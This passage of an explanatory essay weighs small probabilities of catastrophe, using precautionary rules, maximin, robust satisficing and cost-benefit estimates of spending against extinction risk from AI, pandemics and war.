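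If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, such a career saves between 8.2 and 8,200 lives on average. At $4,000 a life, a donor to a bed-net charity could match the lower figure with $33,000 and the higher one with $33 million. So the career saves far more lives than most people's donations at the high end of Wiblin's range, but fewer than many at the low end. This comparison needs no special rule for small probabilities.

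Another way to estimate the chance is to break it into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI this century, and a team of five researchers can raise the chance of making it safe by 0.3 percentage points. The team then has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. On average, each member would save 490,000 lives. This estimate depends mostly on the 0.3 points, which is a guess. If the team were a thousand times less useful, each member would save 490 lives on average.

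Small contributions are easier to defend when they add up. Another commenter on Thornley's post imagined a huge number of people who could each do something like hand over the wallet, and whose actions together would certainly save everyone. It would then be silly for all of them to refuse because each one's chance of making a difference was tiny. Campaign volunteers are in roughly this position, since enough of them can win an election. But if the stranger in the alley is lying, no number of wallets will save anyone. Yudkowsky's test separates the two cases because it applies to the whole effort.

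Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, argues that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and consider this prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Lewis doesn't extend the argument to much smaller probabilities, and accepts that something may be wrong with acting on a chance of one in 10 billion.

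Aviation is an imperfect comparison because there are so many flights. If airlines made 30 million flights a year, a one-in-a-million risk on each would mean about 30 crashes a year. Lewis's asteroid example is closer to the laboratory's case. He puts the chance of a "planet killer" strike at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers are looking. He argues that if such precautions are wasteful, it is because they cost more than they are worth on average, not because the probability is too small to consider. On this view, the laboratory's corrected risk of one in a million is just large enough to count.

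A reader of Lewis's post proposed that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. Good asteroid statistics could justify acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but a made-up figure might be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis shares the intuition but, like Karnofsky, would lower poorly supported estimates inside the calculation.

### Risks on both sides

Cancelling the experiment removes one risk but may leave another in place, because the experiment might teach physicists something that later prevents extinction, such as a better way to deflect asteroids. If the chance of that is also one in a million, cancelling saves 8,200 lives on average and loses the same number, so the experiment should go ahead for its $10 billion in benefits. If the chance of a life-saving discovery is only half as large, cancelling saves 4,100 lives on balance, worth $58 billion, and the laboratory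 should cancel. The experiment is worth its risk only if the discovery is at least about 91% as likely as the disaster.

An experiment could plausibly have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction this century from other causes, the experiment needs only a 1 in 200,000 chance of producing knowledge that would avert it. But if the experiment were cancelled, the laboratory's physicists would work on something else, which might also lead to a useful discovery, so only the difference between the two projects' chances of preventing extinction counts in the experiment's favour.

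Counting future people makes this comparison harder to use. The two chances cancel if they are exactly equal, however many lives are at stake, but otherwise Bostrom's 10^16 future lives make the decision depend on a difference between them of about one in 14 trillion. Nobody can estimate the benefits of unknown physics that precisely, so the more future people an assessor counts, the less useful the calculation is for judging which option is safer.

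In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance at all. The United Nations adopted one such version in its World Charter for Nature of 1982, which holds that where people do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". Because regulation, inaction and everything in between create some risk, Sunstein argues, this rule forbids them all. The rule of Taleb and colleagues against any risk of ruin has the same problem if abandoning a technology could also end in ruin.

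Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so deaths an experiment might cause trouble them more than deaths its results might prevent. They tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. They also focus on hazards that come easily to mind, and on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is. Sunstein still accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, but he wants regulators to include the dangers of the precaution in the same calculation.

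His argument is much less damaging to weaker versions of the principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow that rule and still compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting.

Critics of arguments from enormous stakes make a similar point with rival catastrophes. Someone who wants to ban a technology because it might conceivably end the world must admit that the ban might too, perhaps by causing an economic collapse and then a war. Rival muggers are just as easy to invent. A cult could threaten that a monster will torture a trillion trillion souls unless everyone hands over their savings, and a political movement could claim that only its programme will keep humanity from permanent decline. If the size of a threat were enough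 reason to obey it, people would have to obey all such threats, which is impossible.

The usual reply is that the evidence is seldom equal on both sides. Physicists had scientific reasons to propose strange matter, but nobody has any reason to believe in the cult's monster. Money is limited, so an assessor who compares the threats will pay for protection against a few and ignore the rest. This reply is strong when the probabilities are large enough for evidence to separate them, but weak at one in a sextillion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of a person who makes a stranger late home from work and so changes which child the stranger conceives. That child might be the wisest human being ever to live. At probabilities this small, every action has countless possible effects of the same size, both good and bad.

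Work on AI safety can also do harm. Thornley accepts that someone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe along with the chance of averting one. Many researchers think some respected projects make AI more dangerous, although they disagree about which ones. Suppose a career has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, which gives it an expected benefit of 8,200 lives. If it also has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the expected benefit falls to 820 lives.

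### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Comparing the two sides requires probabilities, and sometimes there are none that anyone trusts. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein cites Jon Elster's remark that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it.

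A range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, wherever in that range the benefits fall. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. The laboratory could use it if its physicists agreed that the risk was between one in a million and one in a thousand, because the experiment fails the price test throughout that range. If they could say only that the risk was between one in a billion and one in a million, breakeven analysis would not settle the matter, because the experiment passes at the low end and fails at the high end.

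An old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein objects that ignorance is no more a reason for equal probabilities than for unequal ones. The result also depends on how someone lists the possibilities. The laboratory gets a 50% risk of extinction if it lists only "extinction" and "no extinction", but 1% if it lists extinction and 99 kinds of harmless result.

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, B is the better choice. If the chance of the bullet were known to be one in 10 million, A might be better, but Gardiner's example supposes that nobody knows the chance.

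Gardiner borrows three conditions for using the maximin rule from the philosopher John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic rather than merely imagined.

The laboratory's experiment meets the last of Rawls's conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on the benefits. Shared among everyone alive, $10 billion is about $1.20 each, which most people would give up to avoid an unknown chance of extinction. A new cancer treatment would be harder to give up. If cancelling the experiment might also lead to extinction, because humanity would lack some discovery it needed, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The choice then depends on the requirement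 that threats be realistic, and judging whether a threat is realistic means making a rough judgement of its probability.

Sunstein is sympathetic to maximin under Rawls's conditions but sees serious problems when removing the worst case would be very costly, create new and uncertain dangers, or rule out a possible "miracle". In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows four exceptions, including cases where the worst outcome is very bad and not improbable, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same precaution in those cases.

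**Robust satisficing** is less extreme. Planners who use it decide what result would be good enough, then look for an option that achieves it under as many plausible assumptions as possible. Suppose the laboratory could redesign its experiment to carry a hundredth of the risk but produce only $6 billion in benefits. The table shows the net benefit of each option at the usual $14.2 million per expected death.

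| Risk of the original design | Run it as planned | Run the redesigned version | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | $9.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $0 |
| One in a million | −$106 billion | $4.8 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$11.6 trillion | −$110 billion | $0 |

If the laboratory considers only the first two risks plausible and wants a gain of at least $4 billion, it should choose the redesigned experiment. A director who assigned a 97% probability to the one-in-a-billion figure and 3% to one in a million would run the original instead, because its average benefit is $6.4 billion, compared with $6.0 billion for the redesign. A laboratory that uses robust satisficing accepts the slightly lower average to protect against a bad mistake.

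The choice changes if the laboratory also considers a probability of 1 in 10,000 plausible, because the redesigned experiment then risks an enormous loss. Planners don't have to assign exact probabilities to the rows in the table, but they still have to judge which rows are too unlikely to include.

A fixed limit on risk is simpler to state. If a regulator allowed no experiment with a risk of extinction above one in 100 million, the redesigned version would comply in the first two rows and the original only in the first. The regulator wouldn't have to put a price on extinction, and a laboratory couldn't evade the limit by promising larger benefits. But the regulator would still need to know which row is true, an objection Kent's critics would also make to his much stricter limit. A limit that applies only to actions also ignores the risk of not acting.

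### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to robust satisficing. They want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of AI risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects could help, because people can soon check them against what happens.

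Protection against pandemics is an example of such a policy. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic as bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. If vaccines for likely virus families and better monitoring can do that for less, a government should pay for them whether or not it expects AI to help someone design a disease that kills everyone. The same measures will be useful if AI does make such a disease possible.

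The main weakness of advising governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile anyway is that these policies may not be enough if the risk is high. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, and all of these policies together lower it to 9%. They are good policies, but they leave 738 million expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restrictions would make things worse whether the risk is high or low, but they would need evidence for that. A government could also postpone strict rules until it knows more. As Sunstein points out, delay has downsides too, and a government often can't weigh them without the information it is waiting for.

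### Spending to protect people alive today

Some economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much governments should spend on these dangers using ordinary probabilities and giving little or no weight to future generations. The economist Charles Jones begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output trying to avoid its mortality risk of around 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the economy's annual output of $85,000 per person.

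Jones then builds a model in which AI might kill everyone at a single point, ten years from now. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each sum equal to a year's GDP halves the removable risk that is left. The model gives no weight to future generations. Its best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also reports the result of changing one assumption at a time.

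| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

At a risk of 0.1%, the best amount to spend is zero. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random ten million times, with risks between 0% and 2%, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

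These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $134,000 and lowers that person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. That is $40 million per death averted, four times what Jones says a life is worth. This seems to be because the equations compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although people pay for ten. When all ten years are counted, the optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%, and it takes a risk of 10% to justify 15.8% of GDP.

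So the model gives much stronger support to someone who thinks the risk is 10% than to someone who thinks it is 1%. At 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected share is about 8%. Jones weighs what people pay against the gain in their own safety, but if Americans paid and everyone in the world became safer, the baseline programme would cost about $1.7 million per death averted.

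Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether society should develop transformative AI at all. They assume that it would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and find that it is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is so low because, with the risk aversion they assume, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount to people's welfare. They calculate that if nobody can stop AI, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the lowest expert estimates of the risk.

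Jones had earlier reached a more permissive result by counting another benefit. If AI also lowers death rates, for example by curing diseases, people may reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it, because someone who would otherwise die of cancer has much more to gain from AI than someone who would only become richer. Leaving out such benefits makes stopping AI look safer than it is.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a programme against several dangers at once. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe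 in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley's programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting by 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

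Most of these choices are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. With a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. A less favourable method values each year of healthy life at $100,000, which lowers the benefit to $412 billion. At $50,000, which American health researchers often cite, the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

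The most doubtful number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match the evidence about this one, and suggesting that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar but offer no measurement. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, which is only 3% of the risk they start from, so their conclusion can hold despite considerable doubt about Ord's figures. If the risk from AI were zero, the programme would have to remove about 8% of the remaining risk from pandemics and war to break even.

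Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations, partly because that one would justify too much. A government that put the far future above everything else might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, or keep people in underground colonies to rebuild civilisation, and voters would reject such policies. Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because precautions overlap. If two measures would each halve a 1% risk, the first cuts it by half a percentage point and the second by only a quarter. For things like refuges, which would save few people alive today, they suggest finding out what citizens would willingly pay. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

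Counting people in every country, a reduction of 0.1 points saves at least 5 million lives on average, for no more than $80,000 each. Cancelling the laboratory's experiment costs $1.2 million per life saved at the corrected risk. If the government could let the experiment run and spend the whole $10 billion on the programme, it would on average save about 125,000 lives and lose 8,200.

Kent would object that a laboratory isn't entitled to endanger everyone just because the proceeds protect more people from something else. The experiment's benefits may also not be money a government can spend. And if both precautions are worth taking, a rich country can cancel the experiment and still pay for the vaccines from its ordinary budget.
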